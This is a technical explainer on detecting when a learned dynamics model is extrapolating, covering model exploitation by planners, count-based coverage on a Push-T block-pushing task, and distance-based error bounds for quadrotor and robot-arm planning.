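# Using training-data coverage to detect when a learned world model is extrapolating

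## Why planners lead a learned model away from its training data

A learned dynamics model predicts how a system will respond to an action. Engineers fit it to recordings of the system instead of deriving it from physics, and a robot or an industrial controller can then use it to simulate actions before taking one. The predictions are usually best in situations where the recordings are plentiful. A planner, the program that searches for good actions, is not inherently restricted to those situations, and when it leaves them, the model's predictions may be wrong without any outward sign. Researchers have therefore devised coverage diagnostics, which are numbers computed from the training data that measure how well those data cover a given situation. For all of these diagnostics, it is an open question how reliably coverage indicates whether a prediction is right.

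### Fitting a model and unrolling it

A learned world model is fitted to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. For a motorized cart, a transition could be its position and speed, the push its motor gave, and its position and speed a fiftieth of a second later. Fitting adjusts the parameters of a function $f$ to bring $f(s_t, a_t)$ as close as possible, on average over the recordings, to the next state $s_{t+1}$. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) fitted neural networks this way for simulated robots, starting from one trial of random control and refitting after every further trial.

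Often the only record of the state is a camera image. The model then usually works in a compressed representation, the latent state, and goes by the name of world model, a term that Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace to an early control system of Schmidhuber's with a separate module for predicting future inputs. A recent example comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*. Their encoder turns an image $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, and their predictor takes $z_t$ and an action and outputs an estimate $\hat z_{t+1}$ of the next latent state. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the encoding of the image that really came next. (A second term in the objective keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same point, which would make prediction perfect and useless.)

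To look further ahead, one feeds the predictions back in:

$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

The resulting sequence is an imagined rollout. Only its first element comes from an observation. After the first step, the model's inputs are its own predictions, whereas in training each prediction started from a real encoded frame.

### The cross-entropy method

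A planner compares sequences of actions by scoring imagined rollouts. Maes and colleagues score each rollout by the squared distance between its last predicted latent state and the encoding of a goal image, so a low score means the model predicts that the actions will reach the goal. They search for a low-scoring sequence with the cross-entropy method (CEM).

1. Sample a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution. The first batch is close to random; *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), for example, starts from zero mean and unit variance.
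2. Unroll each sequence in the model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the few sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Set the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those of the sequences kept, and sample again.

Many implementations return the mean of the last Gaussian as the plan after a fixed number of iterations. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied released planners that, in each of 30 iterations, draw 300 sequences and keep the best 30. Each plan therefore takes 9,000 imagined rollouts, during which the real system does not move. The agent often executes only the first part of the plan, observes where it has ended up and searches again, which is called model predictive control.

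### Why the winning sequence is overrated

Suppose three action sequences each have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the estimates are 10.4, 9.1 and 10.2, the planner chooses the sequence estimated at 9.1, which actually costs 10. Even though each estimate is unbiased, choosing the lowest one favors sequences whose costs the model underestimates. Over many repetitions, the chosen sequence costs an average of 0.85 more than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions. Under the same assumptions, the average gap grows to about 2.0 for the best of 30 candidates and about 2.9 for the best of 300.

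The effect shrinks when the candidates' true values differ more. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three standard deviations apart. This is a problem for CEM, because the sequences in its late batches closely resemble one another.

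So far every candidate had errors of the same size, but a learned model tends to err more where it has seen less data, which pulls the search outward. Suppose a planner compares 100 sequences, all with a true cost of 10. Ninety stay near the training data, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten leave it, where the standard deviation is 1. The lowest predicted cost averages 9.75 among the ninety and 8.46 among the ten, so the planner picks a sequence outside the data about 99 times in 100. If the ten outside sequences instead have a true cost of 11, the planner still picks one of them about two times in three. Ranking sequences by predicted cost is enough to produce this behavior, even if nothing in the planner's objective rewards novelty.

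Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) compare it to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters the input to a trained network until the network gives a desired output. They add that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, planning with the gradient-based optimiser Adam failed completely, while CEM, a cruder search method, still produced good returns.

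Tian and colleagues tracked how exploitation develops during a single search. In their Wall task, an agent must reach a goal through a door between two rooms. On 148 such problems, they executed CEM's current plan in the simulator after every iteration. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept dropping. They also compared predicted and true costs for 50 candidates from the same iteration. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20, by which point CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

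How much this matters varies widely. Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a wider search even improved success on Push-T, where the task is to push a block into position. Replanning also hides much of the damage. On Wall, CEM reached a success rate of 0.88 when searches were cut off after 10 iterations and a second plan was allowed.

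### Three causes of leaving the data

The planner's choice of actions is only one of the ways a model comes to predict outside its training data. Ke, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* that optimising directly over actions can produce states and actions distributed differently from those in training, in regions where the model captures the environment poorly. Low error on held-out recordings gives little protection, because the actions in those recordings were chosen by whoever or whatever collected the data, not by the planner. One remedy is to restrict the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples around the action that an existing control policy would have taken. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation of the model's errors but does not eliminate it.

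Prediction errors can also carry a rollout outside the training data with no planner involved. Each predicted state is slightly off and becomes the input to the next prediction, so after some steps the model may be working from a state that the real system would never occupy. Replaying a recorded action sequence through the model isolates this cause. Whether the error keeps growing, and how fast, depends mostly on the system. Suppose a one-dimensional system multiplies any deviation by $\rho$ at each step and the model adds a fresh error of 0.1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the total error settles at 0.2. With $\rho = 1.1$, it reaches 5.7 after twenty steps. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) reports the same pattern for networks trained on three-dimensional linear systems. The error levelled off quickly for stable systems,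 accuracy collapsed near the edge of instability, and beyond the edge the error grew too fast to compute.

Finally, the environment may change after training. Boney and colleagues mention hardware failures in robots and altered input feeds in industrial plants. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) includes tests on scenes with a palette absent from training. Repainting a scene gives the encoder images unlike any in its training data. But a worn motor can produce different results from familiar states and commands, and a diagnostic that examines only the state and the action will not detect that change.

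### Two kinds of uncertainty

Chua and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about the next state. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, such as a wheel that sometimes slips on gravel, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, including gaps in training coverage, and would vanish with unlimited data.

Randomness in the system and uncertainty from missing data are easy to confuse in practice, because a network can output a variance alongside its predicted next state. Training fits that variance to the scatter in the recordings, so near the data it estimates the system's randomness. Chua and colleagues warn that its values are arbitrary away from the data, so a small variance there doesn't show that the prediction is reliable. They therefore trained five networks on resampled versions of the data and used the differences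 between them as the sign of missing data.

### Coverage and accuracy are separate questions

Whether the training data cover a state and action is a separate question from whether the model predicts the next state correctly. In the cart example, suppose the model is fitted to recordings of pushes between 0 and 5 newtons.

| | Accurate prediction | Inaccurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the data | A push of 3 newtons, with many correct recordings of similar pushes | A push of 3 newtons, but a faulty sensor halved every recorded speed |
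| Outside the data | A push of 8 newtons, and the cart's response is still proportional to force | A push of 8 newtons, and the wheels slip as they never did in the recordings |

Boney and colleagues found that on Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the learned model was very good after a few episodes and the optimised plans stayed within the training data. Penalising unfamiliar plans therefore brought no improvement.

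In the chemical reactor example, the training data came from conventional feedback controllers. The planner, using a model trained on that data, proposed abrupt valve movements that those controllers had little reason to make. The predicted trajectory differed widely from the real one, and the real pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit.

The Wall data contain an error similar to the faulty sensor. Tian and colleagues discovered that the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The released model learned both rates, so it predicts half the true change in position for each action, even though its validation loss is normal. More recordings of the same kind would not fix the error, and the error is not random, so neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty describes it. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to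 0.82.

Good predictions outside the training data are harder to document, because researchers seldom report them. The closest evidence is indirect. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that prediction and planning were both worse in the sparsely covered parts of a block-pushing workspace, but planning success there still began at 80%.

The two mismatched cells lead to different errors. A diagnostic that rejects every unfamiliar action makes the planner give up good plans, and one that accepts every familiar action lets bad plans through. Which cell a case belongs to also depends on the measure of coverage. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions left the range of the training data. Tian and colleagues found that forcing all of these actions back into range did not lower the share of solved problems that CEM went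 on to lose. The plans may still have been outside the data as whole sequences, even though their individual actions were within range.

### Why planners need a substitute for model error

Model error is the difference between the predicted next state and the actual one. A planner can't measure it during planning because the actions haven't been executed yet. In the searches of Tian and colleagues, each sequence spans five predicted steps, so one plan involves 45,000 predicted states, none of which can be compared with a true state. They could compute true costs only because they had a simulator to execute the plans in. A robot can measure the error only for the transition it has just made, which is too late to change the decision that led to it.

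The model's own score does not reliably show which plans will fail. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and measured how well the predicted cost separated later plans that failed from later plans that succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, the highest-scored final candidate succeeded about as often as a randomly chosen one.

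The planner does have the training data and any further models fitted to them. It can use these to count nearby transitions, measure the distance to the closest one, estimate a density, compare several models or train a separate predictor of error. Boney and colleagues give the usual justification for such measures, that the model is likely to make larger errors on unfamiliar trajectories. This assumes that, where the planner searches, large errors on familiar transitions and small errors on unfamiliar ones are both rare.

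## Counting training data by region: a block-pushing task

The most direct way to check coverage is to divide the possible situations into regions and count the training states in each. Joshua Cheung and Zhang He tested this approach in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They used LeWorldModel, the world model of Maes and colleagues, on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block around a square workspace 512 pixels on a side. The training data contain about 3.9 million states from 20,000 expert episodes, which average 196 steps each.

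Cheung and He divided the workspace into an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each 64 pixels wide, and counted the training states whose block centre fell in each cell. They then sorted the cells by count. The emptiest cells, which together hold 25.2% of the states, form the low-support group. The fullest, which together hold 26.3%, form the high-support group, and the rest are medium. The counts don't depend on the model, so training it further can't change which group a cell belongs to.

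Each test problem goes into the group of the cell where its block starts. The test problems also come from recorded episodes. Each one starts from a recorded state, and its goal is the state 25 steps later in the same episode. The planner has 50 steps to reach the goal.

### Worse plans and worse predictions where data are sparse

With the model as released, the planning success rate was 18.28 percentage points higher from high-support starts than from low-support ones. Cheung and He resampled their results and obtained an interval of 2.38 to 39.35 points for this gap. A gap probably exists, but it could be negligible or twice the estimate.

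Predictions were also worse in the sparse cells. Errors in latent states are hard to interpret because the scale differs between models, so Cheung and He trained a decoder, a small network that estimates the physical state from a latent state. They trained it only on encodings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the model's predictions. For each physical quantity, the error is the squared difference between the decoded and true next values, divided by the variance of that quantity in the training data. The error for block position was 0.002127 lower in the high-support group, with an interval of 0.001927 to 0.002353. This interval is much narrower than the one for planning because the test set has 41,983 transitions, while each run has only 50 planning problems.

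"Low support" is relative here. The low-support group contains a quarter of the 3.9 million states, or almost a million. Even if they were spread over nearly the whole grid, each cell would average over 15,000 states, though the number of independent examples is far smaller because successive frames of an episode look much alike. The experiment therefore compares dense coverage with thinner coverage, and doesn't show what happens when the block starts somewhere the data never reached.

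### Falling error without better planning

Cheung and He next trained the model for five more epochs, or passes through the training examples, and saved a checkpoint after each. They did this with three training seeds, which set the random draws, and the table gives averages over the three.

| Extra epochs | One-step error | Success, low support | Success, medium | Success, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
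| 0 | 0.003336 | 80.0% | 90.1% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 0.002268 | 89.2% | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0.002109 | 85.8% | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 0.002071 | 86.7% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 0.002026 | 88.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.002013 | 87.5% | 96.7% | 98.3% |

The first epoch improved both one-step error and planning success. After that, the error kept falling in every training seed, by another 11.2% in total, while overall success rose by 0.22 points. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between one-step error and planning success was −0.010. Adding the starting model changes it to −0.88, but that figure reflects only the improvement in the first epoch, since one evaluation of the starting model enters the calculation three times.

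The high-support group's success rate could not rise because it began at 100%. The low-support group began at 80%, so this limit does not explain why it also stopped improving after one epoch.

This result rests on few attempts. The starting model made 150, only 40 of them from low-support cells, so 80% means 32 successes. The decline in that group between epochs 1 and 5 is two fewer successes in 120 attempts. The starting model's overall success also ranged from 84% to 96% depending on the random draws in planning. Success stayed flat across the later checkpoints, but their errors differ by only about 15%, so larger differences in error may still matter, as the first epoch suggests. The result is a good reason not to choose between similar checkpoints by their one-step error, but it is weaker evidence about how one-step error relates to success in general.

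It does reveal a limit of counting, which measures how much data was available to learn from but not how much of it the model has learned. After one more epoch, the planning gap between high and low support fell from 20 points to 10, although the data in each cell had not changed.

Other experiments have also found more accurate prediction without better planning. On TwoRoom, a navigation task with a door between two rooms, Cheung and He's extra training cut one-step error by 93% but changed planning success by −0.67 points, with an interval that includes zero. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three LeWorldModel checkpoints on the same task, with one-step errors that spanned a sevenfold range. The two most accurate checkpoints reached 94% and 84% of goals 25 frames away, but only 26% and 14% of goals 100 frames away. The least accurate reached 80%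 of goals 100 frames away. Each checkpoint came from a single training seed, and Singh warns that another of his results, though large and carefully controlled, disappeared when he switched checkpoints.

One reason for the split is that a planner can fail even with a perfect model. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates the two sources of failure by executing a whole batch of candidate plans in the simulator. Let $q$ be the physical error a plan really leaves. Let $j$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost, $k^*$ the plan whose true outcome is closest to the goal in latent space, and $m$ the plan with the lowest physical error. Then

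$$q_j - q_m = (q_j - q_{k^*}) + (q_{k^*} - q_m).$$

Suppose these three plans leave the block 12, 9 and 4 pixels from its target. By choosing $j$, the planner leaves the block 8 pixels farther away than the best of the three would. Better predictions could remove 3 of those pixels. The other 5 arise because distance in latent space is a poor measure of distance on the table, and no amount of training data for the predictor will remove them. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for Singh's distant goals, blaming what the planner optimises rather than the predictions.

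Even the part that depends on the model is affected by more than the size of its errors. Planning only requires ranking the candidates correctly, so an error that raises every candidate's score equally does no harm. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), the correction that left more prediction error could still rank candidate plans better. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compared models on sets of 300 candidates and found that models with similar one-step errors had substantially different losses from choosing the wrong candidate.

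### Rebalancing the data

If sparse data cause the poor results in low-support cells, giving those cells more weight in training should help. Cheung and He tried this by resampling a set of 200,000 training windows (short runs of consecutive frames) to favour rare block positions. This raised the low-support share from 27.1% to 43.6%. They kept the starting checkpoint and the numbers of windows and epochs the same.

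Neither of the outcomes Cheung and He had specified in advance changed detectably. Block-position error in the low-support group changed by −0.000036, with an interval of −0.000101 to +0.000032. That change is less than 2% of the original gap of 0.002127, and even the favourable end of the interval is only about 5% of it. Low-support planning success changed by +1.245 points, with an interval of −3.611 to +5.989, which does not rule out a gain of a third of the original planning gap. A secondary measure, the error over the whole physical state, fell by 6.7% in the low-support group, but they had not corrected that result for the number of outcomes they examined.

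This is weak evidence against the idea that sparse data explain the gap. The released model had already trained on the Push-T dataset, so the resampling mostly changed how often it trained on the same episodes. Adding new episodes in the sparse cells could have a different effect.

### What else differs between the cells

The low-support cells lie towards the edges of the workspace. Their states average 160.7 pixels from the centre, compared with 38.7 for the high-support group. Sorting the states by distance from the centre might have given much the same groups, so anything that makes edge positions harder could look like an effect of sparse data. For instance, the agent may have less room to get behind the block there, or the recorded goals may require harder pushes. One could separate these explanations by deleting most of the central data, retraining from scratch, and checking whether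 the centre becomes as bad as the edge, but Cheung and He didn't run that experiment.

The count also leaves out most of what the model receives as input. It ignores the block's angle, the agent's position and the action. Experts who find the block near the left edge presumably push it to the right most of the time, and a cell with 20,000 such pushes tells us little about what happens when a planner tries pushing left. (Work such as *pico-WAM* (2026), which compares training on Push-T demonstrations alone with training that adds further branches, addresses the data's range of actions directly.)

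Finally, only the start of each problem has a support label. The block may leave its cell within the 50 steps, and the planner's imagined rollouts may visit cells that contain neither the start nor the goal. Using the count to diagnose a single prediction would require classifying each imagined state and the action taken in it.

### Turning counts into penalties

An earlier method, Count-MORL, does count states and actions together. It is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset with no further access to the real system. In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, Kim and Oh (2023) fit a dynamics model to the dataset, train the policy on rollouts simulated by that model, and subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the dataset has few similar state-action pairs.

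The penalty shrinks with the square root of the count, for a reason familiar from opinion polls. Suppose a wheel slips on 20% of pushes, and the model estimates that rate from $n$ recordings of the same push in the same state. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/n}$: 0.08 for 25 recordings, 0.04 for 100 and 0.02 for 400. Halving the error takes four times the data. Kim and Oh start from a general version of this result. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

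$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat P, P^\star) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

The left side is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event and can't exceed 1. $\mathcal M$ is a finite set of candidate models that must include the true one, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of recordings of exactly that state and action.

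For a thousand candidate models and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1 at 20 recordings, which is uninformative, and falls to 0.1 only at around 2,000. It also treats each state-action pair separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns from one pair to nearby pairs. Finally, the bound addresses uncertainty from random outcomes, so it doesn't suit a simulator that always returns the same next state for the same state and action, where repeat recordings of a pair add no information.

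Rebalancing on Push-T gave the low-support cells 1.6 times as many training windows. If squared error fell in proportion to $1/n$, as the square-root rule implies, it would have dropped by 38%, but it dropped by only 6.7%. However, the rule assumes that the added data comes from fresh, independent recordings, and most of it didn't.

In a continuous system, no pair of state and action ever recurs exactly, so Kim and Oh have to decide which pairs count as the same. They use hashing, which assigns every input to one of many bins.

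1. A second network takes the dynamics model's internal representation of a state and action and squeezes it through $d$ units, each with an output between 0 and 1.
2. Rounding those outputs gives a string of $d$ zeros and ones, the pair's code.
3. The count $\hat n$ for a code is the number of pairs in the dataset that share it.
4. During an imagined rollout, the method looks up the code of each proposed pair and subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{\hat n}$ from the predicted reward, or $\beta$ if the code never occurs in the data.

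With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.1 for a code with 100 recordings and 0.5 for one with 4. A code with one recording gets the same penalty as a code with none. The technique came from *#Exploration* (2016), which used it for the opposite purpose, giving agents that could still gather data a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ for visiting rare states.

Kim and Oh first checked the counts on small mazes with 256 state-action pairs (64 squares and four moves). The codes reproduced the true count of every pair, which supports the hashing, though an ordinary table could also count the pairs in a maze this small. On twelve standard datasets from simulated running and hopping robots, their policies averaged 78.8 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 68.9 for the best competing method. On an older version of the datasets, the lead was smaller, 69.7 to 66.8. They chose the penalty, rollout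 length and code length separately for each dataset, which inflates the scores.

Kim and Oh never compared a pair's count with the model's prediction error for that pair, so the good policies are only indirect evidence that the counts track model error. They trained several models, each with its own codes, and tried shifting the combined count up or down by half the standard deviation between models. Lower counts, which make recorded pairs look less reliable, did best or tied for best on data from a random policy, while higher counts did best on data that included expert behaviour. The best setting thus varied with the quality of the recorded behaviour, which is separate from the model's accuracy, so the penalty seems to work partly as a control on how closely the policy imitates the data.

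### Why grids run out of data

The Push-T grid works because it divides only two dimensions. The table shows what happens to the same 3.9 million states as the grid includes more of the model's input dimensions, each divided into eight intervals.

| What the grid divides | Dimensions | Cells | Average states per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block position | 2 | 64 | 61,000 |
| Block position and angle | 3 | 512 | 7,700 |
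| Those and the agent's position | 5 | 32,768 | 120 |
| Those and one action | 7 | 2.1 million | 1.9 |
| Those and five actions | 15 | 35 trillion | 0.0000001 |

The last row applies to LeWorldModel, which takes five consecutive actions as input to each prediction. On average, there would be one recorded state per nine million cells. Real data cluster, so some cells would hold many more, but nearly all would be empty, including many right beside a recorded transition.

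Larger cells don't fix the method. Averaging about 100 states per cell in fifteen dimensions leaves only two intervals per dimension, so a block at the left wall shares a cell with a block almost at the centre. More points also lie near a cell boundary as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. If points are spread evenly within their cells, the share within a tenth of a cell's width of a boundary is $1 - 0.8^d$, which is 36% in two dimensions and 96% in fifteen. In fifteen dimensions, a small change in one input could therefore change the count for most points.

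A learned hash avoids part of this problem because its codes capture distinctions that are relevant to the dynamics model. With $d = 50$ there are about $10^{15}$ possible codes, but Kim and Oh report that the number in use doesn't grow exponentially with $d$. In their best runs, each code held 5 to 10 recorded pairs on average. The code length still has to be chosen by trial and error, and it can make a large difference. On one hopping-robot dataset, the score was 90.3 with 32 digits and 111.4 with 50. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that using networks both to model the data and to count them makes the algorithm more complex, and proposes returning to a grid.

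When the count is zero, neither a grid nor a hash shows how unfamiliar an input is. Count-MORL gives the same penalty $\beta$ to an action just beyond the recorded range and one far outside it if both map to unused codes. The distance to the nearest recorded transition distinguishes the two, and it can also be used to bound the error if the system responds smoothly enough.

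## Distance to the nearest training point: a quadrotor and a robot arm

If a learned model is accurate at a recorded point and its error changes slowly from place to place, it must also be fairly accurate nearby. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) built a planner on this reasoning in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* and tested it in simulation on a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors) and a Kuka robot arm with seven joints. The planner avoids states and actions too far from the training data and calculates a limit on how far the robot can stray from the plan.

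### From distance to a bound on model error

Let $x$ stand for a state and an action together, $f^\star(x)$ for the next state of the real system, and $f(x)$ for the model's prediction. The model error is $E(x) = f^\star(x) - f(x)$. At a recorded point $x_i$ the error is known, because the recording includes the true next state. At a new point $x$ the triangle inequality gives

$$\|E(x)\| \le \|E(x_i)\| + \|E(x) - E(x_i)\| \le \|E(x_i)\| + L\,\|x - x_i\|.$$

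The Lipschitz constant of the error, $L$, is the smallest number for which $\|E(x)-E(x')\| \le L\|x-x'\|$ holds for every pair of points in the region considered. It limits how steeply the error can change.

Suppose the cart model from earlier mispredicts speed by 0.02 m/s at a recorded push of 5 newtons, and its error changes by at most 0.01 m/s per newton. At 8 newtons, with position and speed unchanged, the error is at most 0.02 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05 m/s. If the wheels start to slip at 6 newtons, the error rises faster than 0.01 m/s per newton and the bound is wrong. So $L$ has to be valid between and beyond the recordings, where nobody has measured the error.

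Even if the system responds steeply, a model that reproduces the response exactly has $L = 0$, because $L$ depends only on changes in the model's error.

Knuth and colleagues extend the bound from a single point to a whole region:

$$\epsilon = L\,b + e.$$

Here $b$ is the dispersion, the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest training point, and $e$ is the model's largest error on the training points in the region. The sum, $\epsilon$, is an upper bound on the error everywhere in the region.

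The paper's one-dimensional example has a single state variable and no controls. It compares a learned model, which is a straight line, with the true response between −1 and 2. With $L = 0.1919$, $b = 0.3633$ and $e = 0.1161$, the distance term $Lb$ is 0.0697 and the bound $\epsilon$ is about 0.186. Halving the gaps between training points would lower the bound to about 0.151. If the line stays the same, more data cannot lower the bound below 0.116, because $e$ comes from error at points already recorded.

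### Estimating the constant from samples

Calculating $L$ exactly would require knowing the true dynamics everywhere, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, using a second set of samples collected near the training data.

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points. For each pair, divide the change in the error by the distance between the points, which gives a slope.
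2. Keep the steepest slope in the batch.
3. Repeat for many batches and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the steepest slopes. This distribution has a finite upper limit, $\gamma$.
4. Take the fitted $\gamma$ plus a safety margin as the estimate of $L$. For 97.5% confidence, the margin is 1.96 standard errors.

The method relies on a theorem that if the distribution of batch maxima converges as the batches grow, the limiting distribution must belong to one of three families. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper bound. Knuth and colleagues check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a sample departs from a proposed distribution, and reject the estimate if the fit fails the test.

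Their planner needs three such constants, one for the error and two for parts of the learned model. If each estimate is high enough with probability 0.975, independently of the others, then all three are high enough with probability 0.927. Every plan uses the same three estimates, so the remaining 7% is the chance that at least one is too low and every plan loses its guarantee, not a failure rate per flight. Many plans may still succeed without the guarantee.

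### A region with a safety margin

The trusted domain is the region where the planner may work. Knuth and colleagues build it from balls of radius $r$ around the training points, excluding those where the model's error is unusually large. Every point in the domain is within $r$ of a training point, so the error is at most $Lr + e$.

The real system may land up to $\epsilon$ away from the predicted state, so the planner keeps that distance from the domain's edge. It can verify this by finding one training point within $r - \epsilon$ of the proposed state and action. Taking $b = r$, the room left for planning is

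$$r - \epsilon = (1-L)\,r - e.$$

With $L = 0.2$ and $e = 0.05$, a radius of 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.03 and a radius of 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.35. If $L$ is 1 or more, the error bound grows at least as fast as the radius, so no radius leaves a margin. The algorithm therefore starts with a small radius and enlarges it until $r$ exceeds $\epsilon$. It re-estimates $L$ each time because the error may change faster in a wider region, and it fails if $L$ reaches 1.

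Within the domain, the planner uses a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), which grows a tree of reachable states by trying random controls. It accepts a new branch only if the state and control are close enough to the data, no obstacle lies within $\epsilon$ of the new state, and a correction is available for the next step. The correction is a control that the model predicts will take the robot from wherever it has landed to the next planned state. The real system again misses by at most $\epsilon$, so the errors don't accumulate.

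Without corrections, errors can compound as in any imagined rollout. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the bound on their total grows geometrically when the learned transition has a Lipschitz constant above 1. In a two-dimensional test system, Knuth and colleagues made plans that stayed inside the trusted domain, but the system drifted out when they executed the plans without corrections. Its largest deviation averaged 12.8 without corrections and 0.10 with them.

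### Results on the quadrotor and the arm

The baseline was an ordinary RRT that used the same kind of model but skipped the distance checks. The table gives each run's largest deviation from the plan, with corrections switched on for both planners. For the quadrotor, that deviation combines position and angle errors in one number.

| System | Training transitions | Bound $\epsilon$ | Distance-limited planner: average (worst) | Baseline: average (worst) |
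|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.099 (0.199) | 8.7 (15.2) |
| Quadrotor | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.003 (0.008) | 10.6 (153) |
| Arm | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.09 (1.27) |

Knuth and colleagues also give 0.011 as the worst quadrotor deviation, which doesn't change the comparison. They favoured the baseline by also planning with a second model, trained on about 10% more data, and reporting the better result. In tests with obstacles, their method had no collisions in 500 quadrotor runs and 20 arm runs, while baseline plans for both robots ended in collisions.

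The bound held in every reported run, but its tightness varied widely. The worst quadrotor deviation was less than a tenth of $\epsilon$, so the planner kept far more clearance than it needed. In the arm's obstacle test, the worst deviation was 0.107 against a bound of 0.111, so the arm would have exceeded the bound if the estimate of $L$ had been slightly lower.

The baseline's failures are harder to interpret because it also skipped the check that a correction exists, so the comparison tests closeness to the data and controllability together. One quadrotor result does point to model error, because corrections computed from the model increased the baseline's average deviation from 4.3 to 10.6. Knuth and colleagues infer that the model was highly inaccurate in the regions those plans passed through. They also suspect that the baseline found arm plans faster (0.17 seconds versus 1.55) because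 it exploited model errors outside the trusted domain.

The quadrotor's training data evenly fill a box of positions, angles and controls, so a planner confined to that box might have done about as well as one that measured distance to the nearest training point. Knuth and colleagues didn't try this.

### Robots with fewer controls than states

The one-step correction requires at least as many controls as states. The quadrotor in these tests has six of each, whereas a real one has four rotors. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) removed the requirement.

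They first tighten the bound by choosing the best training point for each new point:

$$\|E(x)\| \le \min_i \left\{ L\,\|x - x_i\| + \|E(x_i)\| \right\}.$$

The nearest training point doesn't always give the smallest bound. With $L = 0.2$, a point 0.1 away with an error of 0.09 gives a bound of 0.11, while one 0.3 away with an error of 0.01 gives 0.07.

They then replace the one-step correction with a controller that pulls the system back gradually. A contraction metric is a measure of distance, possibly different at each state, under which the gap between the actual and planned trajectories shrinks at some rate $\lambda$ if the model is exact. Model error pushes the trajectories apart, so the size of the error and $\lambda$ together determine the width of a tube around the plan that should contain the real trajectory.

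A robot farther from its plan may also be farther from the data, where the bound on model error is larger. This effect reduces the rate to $\lambda - L\kappa$, where $\kappa$ depends on the metric and the controller. For a 22-dimensional simulated rope, the reported constants give a rate of about +0.02. For a quadrotor with six states and two controls, they give about −0.06. Because this rate is negative, the calculated tube keeps widening, and the guarantee becomes less useful as plans get longer.

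Chou and colleagues compared their method with four others that omitted part of it. The table shows how often the real trajectory left the calculated tube.

| Assumed model error | Where the planner may go | Car | Quadrotor | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance bound | Trusted domain | 0 of 50 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 10 |
| Average training error | Trusted domain | 6 of 50 | 14 of 65 | 10 of 10 |
| Largest training error | Trusted domain | 0, with no plan found in 19 of 50 | No plan found | 6 of 10 |
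| Largest training error | Anywhere | 48 of 50 | 32 of 65 | 10 of 10 |
| Distance bound | Anywhere | 43 of 50 | 65 of 65 | 9 of 10 |

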